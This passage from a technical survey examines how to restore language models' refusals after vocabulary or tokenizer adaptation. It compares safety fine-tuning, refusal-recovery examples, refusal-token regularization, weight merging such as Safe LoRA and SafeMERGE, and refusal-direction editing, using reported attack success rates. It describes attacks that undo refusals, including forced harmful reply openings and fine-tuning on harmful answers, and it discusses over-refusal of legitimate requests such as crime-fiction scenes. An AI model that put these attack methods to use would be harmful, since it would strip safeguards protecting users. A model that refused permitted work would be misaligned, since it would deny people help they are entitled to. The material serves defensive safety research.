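3. add harmless requests with normal answers, including some requests that resemble harmful ones,
4. train the model briefly on the mixture,
5. test it on new harmful and harmless requests, and compare the results with the original model's.

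The training lowers a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · [−log π(refusal | harmful request)] + (1 − α) · [−log π(answer | harmless request)]

Suppose α is 0.2, and the model gives a short refusal a probability of 0.1 and a short normal answer 0.5. The loss is 0.2 × 2.30 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 1.02. If training raised the refusal to 0.9 but lowered the normal answer to 0.2, the loss would rise to about 1.31. The harmless examples therefore discourage the model from refusing everything. When Wolf and colleagues trained a model on harmful requests without harmless examples, it declined almost half of ordinary instructions.

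A developer can mix the safety examples into the adaptation training or train on them afterwards. If the adaptation ends with another change to the weights, such as ElChat's merging, that change could undo part of the safety training. It therefore seems safer to do the safety training last, though this is an inference.

### Imitating refusals or preferring them

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate a safe reply, whereas preference training teaches it to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared four supervised methods with two preference methods, DPO (which Q-resafe also uses) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the supervised loss). They deliberately damaged the models by training them on harmful answers, then tried to repair them with 950 examples from the public safe-rlhf dataset. Three model judges decided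 by majority vote whether each of 1,900 replies was unsafe.

The table shows the approximate percentage of unsafe replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The original model's percentage was 35%. LoRA and its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA use supervised training.

| Method that caused the damage | Before repair | LoRA repair | ORPO repair | DPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74 | 43 | 42 | 74 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 42 | 40 | 70 |
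| AdaLoRA | 76 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| ORPO | 76 | 42 | 38 | 0 |

Supervised repair brought every model close to the original. DPO removed almost all unsafe replies from some models but had no effect on those damaged with LoRA and QLoRA, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Where DPO worked, it lowered the average score on four ability tests by about 9 or 10 points, compared with 3 to 5 for LoRA. A model that goes from 76% unsafe replies to none, when the original gave 35%, may now refuse too much, but Zhang and colleagues report no over-refusal rate.

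Repair can make a model less safe if it had lost little safety to begin with, as happened with Gemma 2 9B. LoRA training on harmful answers had raised its share of unsafe replies only from 2% to 9%. Repair with LoRA then raised that share to about 28%, and repair with ORPO raised it to about 42%, while DPO lowered it to about 6%. The preference data may explain the increases. The better reply in each pair only has to be safer than the other, so it may still be a poor example for a model that already refuses well. LoRA and ORPO train the model to imitate that reply, whereas DPO uses only the comparison between the two.

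Harmful answers caused this damage, so the percentages don't predict what would happen after training on plain text in a new language. But they show that a developer should measure refusals before and after the repair, and try more than one method.

### When the original safety data are secret

Companies rarely publish the examples they used to train their models to refuse. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the original model generate replacements before fine-tuning. They tell the model that it refused a request on some topic, such as theft or cybercrime, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first few words of the reply, so the model continues by inventing a request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 topics gives 19,456 requests, which the model then answers.

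The researchers filter the requests in three ways. They use a small language model to measure how predictable each request is, and discard the most and least predictable 5%. When the embeddings of two requests have a cosine similarity above 0.85, they keep only one. They also drop any request whose similarity to its topic word is below 0.5.

A judge model, WildGuard, then identifies unsafe replies, usually less than 10% of the total. For each one, the researchers resubmit the request with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. They then pair the new refusal with the original request. Where possible, these corrected pairs make up half of the safety examples used in training. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

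Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful, averaged over four safety tests and, for the fine-tuned models, also over the five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Generated by the model |
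|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

Three of the four models were much less safe with BeaverTails than with no safety data, even though the researchers had removed every reply labelled unsafe. Together with the Gemma result, this is a strong reason to check a public dataset's replies before training on them. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models whose original safety data are public. Training on those data gave a harmful share of 0.6%, about the same as training on the generated examples.

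The generated examples rarely reduced accuracy on the new task by more than a point. Mistral was the main exception, losing 9 points on a test of pronouns and 4 on medical questions, although its scores varied widely between runs.

Nearly all of the benefit for Llama came from the rewritten refusals. With unfiltered requests and the model's own replies, the harmful share was 5.9%, and applying the three filters barely changed it (6.0%). Dropping the unsafe replies lowered it to 5.0%, while replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. So the method taught Llama to refuse requests it used to answer, in addition to preserving its existing refusals.

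Some of those requests may deserve an answer. For example, Fang and colleagues present Llama's agreement to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as a failure. A model that learns to refuse such requests could become less useful to novelists, and they did not test for over-refusal.

More safety data did not always help. When the researchers raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30% while training Llama on mathematics, harmful replies to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that the extra data adds noise. Alternatively, there may not have been enough rewritten refusals, so ordinary replies made up more of the mixture.

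This approach should work for a vocabulary change, because the original model can write the examples as text before the change and the new tokenizer can tokenize them afterwards. This is an inference, since Fang and colleagues kept each model's tokenizer.

### Refusing after a bad start

Ordinary safety examples teach a model how to begin its reply to a harmful request, but not how to stop if it has begun to comply. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly

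P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(continuing | harmful opening).

Suppose a model writes a harmful opening for 1% of requests and continues it 95% of the time, so it gives a harmful answer to about 1% of requests. If new tokens or further training made it write harmful openings for 60% of requests, it would give harmful answers to 57%. If it continued those openings only 5% of the time, it would give harmful answers to 3%.

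Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second probability with 256 "safety recovery examples". Each has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text contains the first k tokens of the harmful answer and then switches to the refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. A reply about burglary might read "First, find a house that I cannot fulfill your request." People don't write like this, so ordinary training data contain few such examples. The full objective is to minimize

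α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)].

E means the average over examples. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The first term scores only the refusal, so the training doesn't reward the harmful opening. In the second term, x′ is a harmless Alpaca instruction and y′ is the original model's own answer to it. The researchers set α to 0.2.

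They applied this training to an undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they forced replies to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same requests, an attack that adds text to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model also kept more of its refusals after later fine-tuning on harmless data, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove them.

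*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training. When already far into a harmful reply, it refused about half of the time, whereas the ordinary version almost never did. It refused more often near the start of the reply. The training did not increase over-refusal; the model declined 12.8% of XSTest requests, compared with 14.0% before.

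Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that safety training stays shallow because the training signal weakens at later positions in a reply. Their alternative compares the chat model with its base version and finds the 100 tokens whose scores the base model raises most relative to the chat model. These are mostly punctuation and common words rather than harmful terms. Training on harmful examples then penalizes high scores for these tokens, and a second loss pulls the model towards a combined teacher:

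teacher score = 1.2 × chat score − 0.2 × base score

If the chat model scores a token at 3 and the base model scores it at 5, the teacher's score is 2.6, which is even further from the base model's score.

On Llama 2, this did about as well as recovery examples. With a forced harmful start, the attack success rate was 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples and 23.0% for the original model. It also restored refusals weakened by fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 25.5% of AdvBench requests after fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset, and to 1.0% after the repair, slightly below the original model's 1.4%. But with a forced harmful start, the attack success rate for repaired models was 44.5%, close to the 47.4% of a model that had never lost its refusals. Restoring ordinary refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from a forced harmful start.

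A developer who has changed a model's vocabulary would find recovery examples easier to use than the method of Bach and colleagues, because the examples are only text. That method combines the scores of two models token by token, so both must have the same vocabulary as the model being trained.

### Holding refusal tokens steady

Instead of repairing refusals afterwards, a developer can limit how far training changes the tokens that matter most. Qi and colleagues do this by position. They multiply each reply token's usual training signal by

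weight = 2σ(β · log[π_original / π_tuned]),

where σ is the logistic function and the two probabilities are those the original and current models give to that token. At first the models agree, so the weight is 1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token of a reply, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has raised a token's probability tenfold, the weight is 0.02 at the second position but 0.89 at the tenth. The opening words therefore soon stop changing, while the rest of the reply can adapt.

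After fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries, Llama 2's attack success rate was 3.2% with this constraint and 23.4% without it, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate only from 1.5% to 3.3%, and the constraint lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. This method would fit only the chat training that follows continued pretraining, because plain text has no reply and therefore no first reply token.

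PACT, introduced by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, selects tokens by identity instead of position. The researchers gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, then compared its token probabilities along the safe replies with those of the base version. Each token v gets the score

d(v) = average of [p_chat(v) − p_base(v)],

and the 50 highest scorers become the safety tokens. The top of the list includes "I", "'m" and "cannot". Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model reduced its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens had almost no effect.

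During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the normal loss:

L = L_task + 3 · L_safety

L_safety is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' probabilities over the safety tokens. It gives more weight to tokens with a higher d(v). Harmful training text can make the original model less likely to refuse, so PACT also uses the original model's predictions with the user's request removed from the input, mainly at the start of the reply.

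PACT's largest gains came when 10% of the training data was harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the attack success rate on one test was 87% with ordinary fine-tuning and zero with PACT. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 only on harmless news articles, the rate was 7% for the original model, 8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6% with PACT. Ordinary fine-tuning did little damage there, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

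Safety token regularization is simpler, and its evidence from harmless data is stronger. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, choose one or more words that are common in refusals, such as "I", "cannot" and "can't". They then penalize changes in the raw scores of the matching tokens:

L = L_task + λ · average over positions of Σₖ (original scoreₖ − current scoreₖ)²

If the original model scores "I" at 8 and the current one scores it at 6, that position adds 4λ before averaging. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca with LoRA, the share of harmful replies rose from zero to 23.7% or 31.7%, depending on the size of the added matrices. Constraining "I" alone reduced these rates to 2.9% and zero. For a newer Llama model, it reduced the rates from 13.8% and 14.5% to 3.1% and 1.5%. The constraint made each training step take about a third longer.

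Constraining randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the model close to its original state rather than from protecting refusal words.

This penalty doesn't limit the scores of newly added tokens, which is a problem for vocabulary expansion. Suppose "I" scores 8 and its only serious competitor, a new Telugu token, scores 5. "I" then has a probability of about 95%. If training raises the Telugu token's score to 9, the probability of "I" falls to 27%, but the penalty stays at zero because the score of "I" hasn't changed. A developer would need to limit the new tokens' scores as well. This follows from the formula, but Bach and Tran did not add any tokens, so their experiments did not test it.

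### When "I'm sorry" splits differently

A list of safety tokens belongs to one tokenizer. In the Qwen2.5 list, "I" and "'m" are separate tokens. Imagine a new tokenizer that has a single token for "I'm", and suppose the original model starts its refusals like this:

| Opening | Original tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | "I" (0.90), then "'m" (0.80) | "I'm" (0.72) |
| "I" followed by another word | "I" (0.90), then another token (0.20) | "I" (0.18) |

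Each refusal wording has the same probability in both columns, but the correct target for "I" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.18. A developer who kept the old list would push "I" towards 0.90 and leave "I'm", now the most important token, unprotected. The error could be worse if the program stores the list as token numbers, because the old number for "cannot" might now belong to an unrelated token.

The list must therefore be rebuilt after a tokenizer transfer, though this is an inference from how the methods work, since neither study changed a tokenizer. For safety token regularization, the developer can split the refusal words again with the new tokenizer. PACT needs a chat model and a base model that both use the new tokenizer, and such a pair may not exist. Both methods also compare the original and current models at every position, so the developer needs a way to match their predictions when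 the two tokenizers split text differently, as in cross-tokenizer distillation.

Vocabulary expansion is easier because most English text still splits into the same tokens, so an English list should still work. That list wouldn't protect refusals in the new language, which begin with different words and perhaps with new tokens.

### Which language to train in

English safety examples are plentiful, but a language such as Burmese has few training conversations of any kind. It is still largely unknown whether English examples are enough to restore refusals after a model learns a new language, and the evidence is indirect.

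Some evidence suggests that languages share part of the refusal mechanism. In their study of realignment, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Poppi and colleagues that harmful training examples in one language can make a multilingual model unsafe in others. If damage spreads between languages, a repair might too. But breaking a shared part could disable refusals in every language, while restoring it would help only in those where the model also recognizes the harm and can write a refusal.

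The chat vector experiments support a partial transfer of safety from English to Chinese. Weights from an English-centred chat model made a Chinese model with added tokens safer, but the model also needed instruction tuning in Chinese to answer the crime prompts both safely and in Chinese. The experiments tested adding weights rather than training on examples, so they support using examples in both languages but don't show how much of each is needed.

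The way embeddings are trained is another reason to include the new language in the safety examples. English requests rarely contain new tokens, so English safety examples barely train the new tokens' input vectors. In the output head, the same examples lower the scores of new tokens wherever an English word is the correct next token. That should help protect English refusals, but it could also teach the model to refuse in English when the user writes in Telugu. This is an inference from how the loss works, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

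A cautious developer would therefore use English examples to restore the old refusals and add translated ones, with replies in the user's language. A fluent speaker should check the translations, since a mistranslated request may no longer be harmful. The mixture also needs harmless requests with normal answers in the new language. Otherwise, the model could learn to refuse requests just because they are in that language. If users also type the language in Latin letters, some examples should be written that way too, because refusals can fail when only the script changes, as the Arabizi results show.

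## Restoring refusals by merging or editing weights

A developer who still has the original chat model can use its weights to restore refusals, with few or no new safety examples. The chat vector and ElChat's merging do this by applying one rule to whole layers. More selective methods change only the weights that seem to have lost their safety. Researchers designed most of these methods for fine-tuning that doesn't change the vocabulary, so a developer who has added tokens has extra problems to solve.

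### Shrinking unsafe updates: Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the difference between a chat model and its base version shows which weight changes make a model safe. For each matrix that fine-tuning has changed by ΔW, their method:

1. subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V,
2. builds a matrix C from V and multiplies the update by it,
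3. measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and C · ΔW,
4. replaces ΔW with C · ΔW if the similarity is below a threshold τ.

The formulas are

V = W_chat − W_base
C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Suppose a matrix has a single column, V is (0, 0.5) and the update is (2, 1). Then C · ΔW is (0, 0.5), and its cosine similarity with the update is about 0.45. With τ at 0.6, the method keeps only (0, 0.5).

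C is a fast approximation of a true projection, but it also shrinks the update. For a square matrix, it multiplies an update by an average factor equal to the typical size of V's entries. Those entries are the changes chat training made to individual weights, and they are far smaller than 1, so the method may work largely by returning the selected matrices to their original values. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and one result fits it. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues applied C to every update, and the attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as the original model's rate.

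Safe LoRA also worked after harmless training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised Llama 2's attack success rate, measured with a keyword judge, to 86.7%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 6.7%, while the MT-Bench conversation score rose from 5.06 to 5.62. For Llama 3 8B trained on harmless dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was already low and went from 7.3% to 7.0%, while the summary score fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

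The difference V is an imperfect guide to safety, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions. *CSULoRA* (2026), which gradually shrinks the less safety-related parts of an update, warns that V may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other learning.

### Merging selected layers: SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but a different replacement. They first train a separate set of LoRA matrices on 100 to 2,500 public safety examples. Where the task update fails the test, they mix in the safe one:

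ΔW_merged = α · ΔW_task + (1 − α) · ΔW_safe

With α at 0.8, an entry of 0.10 in the task update and the matching entry of −0.05 in the safe update merge to 0.07. A developer trains the safe matrices once per model and can reuse them for other tasks. The best settings were around 0.7 for τ and 0.7 to 0.8 for α. At those settings, the method merged 28 of Llama 2's 64 LoRA updates.

The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Unsafe" is the percentage of unsafe replies to DirectHarm requests.

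| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unsafe | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| | GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| | GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Unsafe | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| | GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
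| | GSM8K | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |

SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than the original chat model and lowered none of their mathematics scores by more than half a point. The extra safety comes from the new safety examples, so the method is partly retraining. Djuhera and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates. They found almost no change in MMLU scores, but the original Llama 2 scored 23.6% in their tests, which is below chance, so a loss in that model would hardly show.

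Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved, instead of by the similarity test, lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score to 42.1% and gave an unsafe rate of 17.4%. Kaya similarly found in rounding experiments that the pattern of a weight change affects refusals more than its size.

### Choosing individual weights: SOMF and NLSR

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, decide separately for each weight how much of the fine-tuning to keep. Their method, SOMF, calculates

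δ = θ_tuned − θ_safe
θ_new = θ_safe + λ · (m ⊙ δ)

where θ stands for all the weights, λ sets the overall strength, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each weight. With λ at 1, a weight of 0.20 in the safe model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one returns to 0.20 if its mask value is 0, and stays at 0.30 if it is 1. The researchers learn the mask by DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, leaving the weights themselves fixed. SOMF therefore still needs safety data and some training.

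In two of the tests, which resemble language adaptation, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model safety training, then fine-tuned it on Chinese or Hindi instructions. GPT-3.5 compared the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful questions with those of the model before safety training. A higher score means GPT-3.5 more often judged the fine-tuned model's reply less harmful.

| Test | Safe model | After Chinese | Repaired | After Hindi | Repaired |
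|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 76.2 | 40.0 | 86.2 | 25.5 | 78.9 |
| BeaverTails | 52.8 | 24.8 | 44.5 | 8.6 | 39.6 |

These figures are for the better of two versions of SOMF, and they measure a preference for harmless replies rather than refusal rates. The repair hardly changed the language scores, which rose from 59.2% to 60.6% in Chinese and fell from 40.1% to 40.0% in Hindi. But guessing would give 50% on the Chinese test and 33% on the Hindi one, so the models showed little ability on these tests even before the repair.

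Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, choose the weights without training a mask. Their method has four steps:

1. build a reference model that is safer than the original,
2. find the weights that contribute most to safe replies,
3. compare those weights in the reference and fine-tuned models, layer by layer,
4. copy the reference values into the layers that differ most, with some randomness in the choice of layers.

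The first step extends the line from a model with supervised safety training to one with additional preference training:

W_reference = (1 + β) · W_preference − β · W_supervised

If a weight is 0.10 after supervised training and 0.20 after preference training, and β is 0.9, the reference value is 1.9 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29. For the second step, the method records a layer's outputs on safe replies, finds their main directions U, and calculates UUᵀW. The entries with the largest absolute values mark the important weights, and by default the method selects 20% of the weights. The researchers call these weights "neurons", but they are entries in the LoRA matrices.

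The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful.

| Task | Measure | No repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Unsafe | 56.6 | 52.1 | 20.4 |
| | Accuracy | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| News topics | Unsafe | 55.7 | 48.5 | 19.7 |
| | Accuracy | 88.8 | 75.7 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | Unsafe | 53.2 | 45.0 | 15.4 |
| | Accuracy | 51.0 | 27.2 | 55.6 |

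Much of the gain comes from choosing which weights to restore, since restoring random ones left the unsafe rate on the sentiment task at 46.1%. Using a safer reference model also helps. In a separate comparison on news topics, the unsafe rate was 29.9% with this extended reference and 44.4% without it. Fine-tuning on only harmless data did less damage to safety.

Safe LoRA lowered the mathematics score by 24 points here, but it lowered no score by as much as two points in Djuhera and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different thresholds, and the LoRA matrices here were 16 times as large. A threshold that works for one model and training run may therefore work poorly for another.

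Yi and colleagues also restored one block of layers at a time. Restoring layers 8 to 11 reduced unsafe replies the most, but it also substantially reduced accuracy on news topics. When Zong and colleagues copied weights into unsafe models, their searches selected the same block first. The layers that help most with refusals may therefore also be important for the new task.

### Strengthening the refusal direction: ROSI

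Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, copy no weights from another model. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), measures the refusal direction with 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and scales it to length 1, giving ŝ. It then edits matrices in the body whose output goes into the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to:

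W_new = W + α · ŝ · w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input x, the output changes by α · (w̄ · x) · ŝ.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so their mean w̄ is (0.5, 1). Let the refusal direction ŝ be (0, 1) and α be 0.5. For the input (2, 1), the old output is (2, 2) and w̄ · x is 2, so the new output is (2, 3), which is further along the refusal direction. For the input (2, −3), w̄ · x is −2, so the output moves from (2, −6) to (2, −7), away from refusal. The formula doesn't guarantee more refusals, so the evidence for ROSI has to come from its experimental results.

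Those results were good in models that already refuse. Among nine chat models, the refusal rate rose most in Yi 6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%, and in Llama 3.2 1B, from 79.5% to 92.7%. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. The clearest drawback was in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which answered 91.4% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, down from 98.6%. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report results on borderline requests like those in XSTest.

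A model that has lost its refusals is harder to repair. The researchers tested four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. To measure a useful direction, they had to add a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed the prompt after the edit. Refusals then rose from 23.5% to 46.0% in the weakest model and from 65.8% to 100% in the best case. Without the prompt, the edit lowered refusals in three of the four models. A developer whose adapted model rarely refuses could therefore weaken its refusals further by measuring the direction without such a prompt.

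Where the refusal direction is measured may also matter. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a direction measured at the attention output protected Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while one measured in the residual stream, as in ROSI, did not. That study changed activations during generation rather than weights.

It is unclear from the ROSI paper whether the method edits the embedding table. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but they name only the attention and MLP output matrices, "among others". Arditi and colleagues count the embedding table as such a matrix, so a literal reading of the ROSI description includes it.

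The formula suggests leaving it out. For an embedding table, x selects a single token, so w̄ · x is just the average of the numbers in that token's vector e:

e_new = e + α · mean(e) · ŝ

With the same α and ŝ as before, a token at (3, 1) moves to (3, 2), towards refusal, while a token at (1, −3) moves to (1, −3.5), away from it. The direction of the push does not depend on whether the token is harmful. If the model uses the same table as its output head, the edit also changes the score of every token.

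### When the embedding tables no longer match

A vocabulary change leaves the matrices in the body the same shape, so a developer can still subtract or merge them. For layers trained in full, as in ElChat, Hsu and colleagues give a version of Safe LoRA that needs no LoRA matrices:

W_new = W_original + C · (W_adapted − W_original)

The adapted model's input embedding and output head no longer match the original model's in size, so a program can't subtract one from the other when one table has 128,000 rows and the other has 138,000. ROSI avoids this problem because it uses only the adapted model.

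Suppose the original vocabulary has three tokens, "re", "fuse" and "d", and a developer adds "refuse" and "refused", then trains the model. There are three ways to handle the embedding table.

| Token | Original | Adapted | Skip | Match | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "re" | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| "fuse" | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 2) |
| "d" | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
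| "refuse" | none | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "refused" | none | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |

Leaving the embedding table out of the repair keeps everything the model learned about the new tokens, but also any damage to the old ones. The main experiments in Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE left the table out because they trained only two attention matrices per layer. If a developer trains new token embeddings alongside LoRA matrices, as *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) describes, repairing only the LoRA matrices would leave those embeddings unchanged.

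**Matching** merges the original and adapted embedding rows of shared tokens, here with equal weight, and leaves the new tokens' rows unchanged. The new rows are then used with shared rows that have changed since the two were trained together. Of the embedding rows, ElChat restores only those of the special tokens, copying the original rows in full.

**Rebuilding** restores the original rows and uses them to make the new ones, here by mean initialization. This removes all the damage to the table, but also everything the table gained from training. *SeMe* (2025) describes a more thorough kind of rebuilding for models with different tokenizers. The developer maps one vocabulary onto the other, trains new models that share one structure to imitate the originals' predictions, and merges the new models.

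Developers should match rows by the token's text, not by row number. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes merging two model families whose vocabularies were the same size but had different tokens at 14 row numbers. Two more rows differed between the base and instruction-tuned versions of one family. The researchers left all 16 rows out of the merge. Including them would not have raised an error, because the shapes matched. *TokSuite* (2025) avoids such mistakes by comparing tokens as bytes, after accounting for differences in how tokenizers mark spaces and word pieces.

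Fine-tuning software can also change whether a model's input embedding and output head share one table. *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that Unsloth, a fine-tuning toolkit, splits a shared table in two when a developer adds tokens and then fine-tunes. The adapted model then has two tables where the original had one, and each needs its own repair.

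### Can the original body use the new vectors?

Every repair that moves the body back towards the original relies on the original weights still working with the adapted embeddings. They may not if the two changed together. As a simplified example, suppose the body produces a refusal signal by taking the dot product of a token's vector with the body's weights, (1, 0). A token at (2, 0) gives a signal of 2. Training then moves both the token and the body's weights to (1, 1), so the signal is still 2. Restoring the body's weights to (1, 0) without restoring the token reduces the signal to 1, which weakens the refusal.

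The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Minixhofer and colleagues' embedding swap worked, but the two sets of vectors were almost identical. Smith and colleagues' frozen-body experiments suggest that the original body can use new vectors trained to fit it, but may fail with old vectors that have drifted. ElChat trains the tables and the outer layers together, so its vectors may not fit the original body. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) proposes building vectors for new words from the activations that the body already produces for them, which should reduce the risk of a mismatch.

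After vocabulary expansion, a developer could test the assumption directly with English requests that split into the same tokens as before. The test would combine each body with each set of tables:

| Body | Tables | What a loss of refusals would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | The baseline |
| Original | Adapted | The tables are damaged or no longer fit the original body |
| Adapted | Original | The body is damaged or no longer fits the original tables |
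| Adapted | Adapted | The combined effect |

The second row is the most useful because it shows roughly how much a developer can gain by restoring the body alone. If the model in that row still refuses, merging the body is promising, but if it produces nonsense or harmful answers, the tables need fixing first. The test wouldn't cover requests that contain new tokens, which the original tables lack.

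### Which methods have been tried

The papers that introduced Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, SOMF, NLSR and ROSI describe no tests on models with changed vocabularies. However, Djuhera and colleagues applied SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA to telecom models after continued pretraining, which is closer to a vocabulary change than ordinary fine-tuning is.

| Method | What it needs besides the changed model | Test with a changed vocabulary |
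|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Original chat and base models | None described |
| SafeMERGE | The same, plus safety examples | None described |
| SOMF | Original safe model and preference pairs | None described |
| NLSR | Two versions with safety training, plus safe replies | None described |
| ROSI | 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions | None described |
| Chat vector | Original chat and base models | Yes, with safety prompts in Chinese |
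| ElChat | Original chat model | Yes, but without a refusal test |

The chat vector therefore has the most direct evidence, although Huang and colleagues started from an adapted base model rather than an adapted chat model. For a chat model with added tokens, SafeMERGE seems the most promising of the untested methods, because it restored refusals in several models with little loss in performance and doesn't need to change the embedding tables. ROSI is easier to apply, but it depends on a refusal signal that the adaptation may have weakened.

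### Regained refusals and lost abilities

Moving weights back towards the original can also undo what the model learned in fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues measured this with two less selective methods. The first merged all of the fine-tuned model's weights with the original chat model's. For Qwen2.5, this lowered the unsafe rate from 22.1% to 17.7%, but it also lowered the mathematics score from 77.0% to 65.7%, which erased half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The second, RESTA, subtracts the weight changes that a model learns from harmful examples. On Llama 2 after medical training, RESTA left fewer unsafe replies than SafeMERGE, 5.8% compared with 8.1%. But it reduced accuracy on medical questions from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the original model's 55.2%, while SafeMERGE kept accuracy at 72.2%.

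SafeMERGE has the same trade-off in a milder form. Raising τ merges more layers, and lowering α gives the safe update more weight. Both make the model safer but eventually reduce its accuracy on the new task. Merging as few as eight layers removed much of the harm.

Merging may erase a new language more easily than a gain in mathematics, because the original model had much less ability in that language than in mathematics. Adding the chat vector at full strength made Chinese-LLaMA safe, but most of its replies were then in English. A developer could start by merging a few layers and gradually increase the number, testing refusals, answers to harmless requests, and fluency in the new language at each step.

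## Adding refusals while the model generates

A developer can also leave the changed model's weights alone and intervene each time it answers. They can let a second model with intact refusals influence the first few tokens of the reply, add safety instructions to the prompt, filter requests and replies with a separate classifier, or adjust the model's internal vectors as it runs. Researchers have tried each method on ordinary chat models, specialized models or base models, but apparently not on models with changed vocabularies.

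### Why two models' probabilities don't line up

Earlier methods relied on averaging two models' next-token probabilities entry by entry, which requires a shared vocabulary. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, describes using a small safe model to guide a large one, but both must have the same vocabulary. After a tokenizer transfer, the original chat model is the obvious guide, but its vocabulary no longer matches that of the transferred model.

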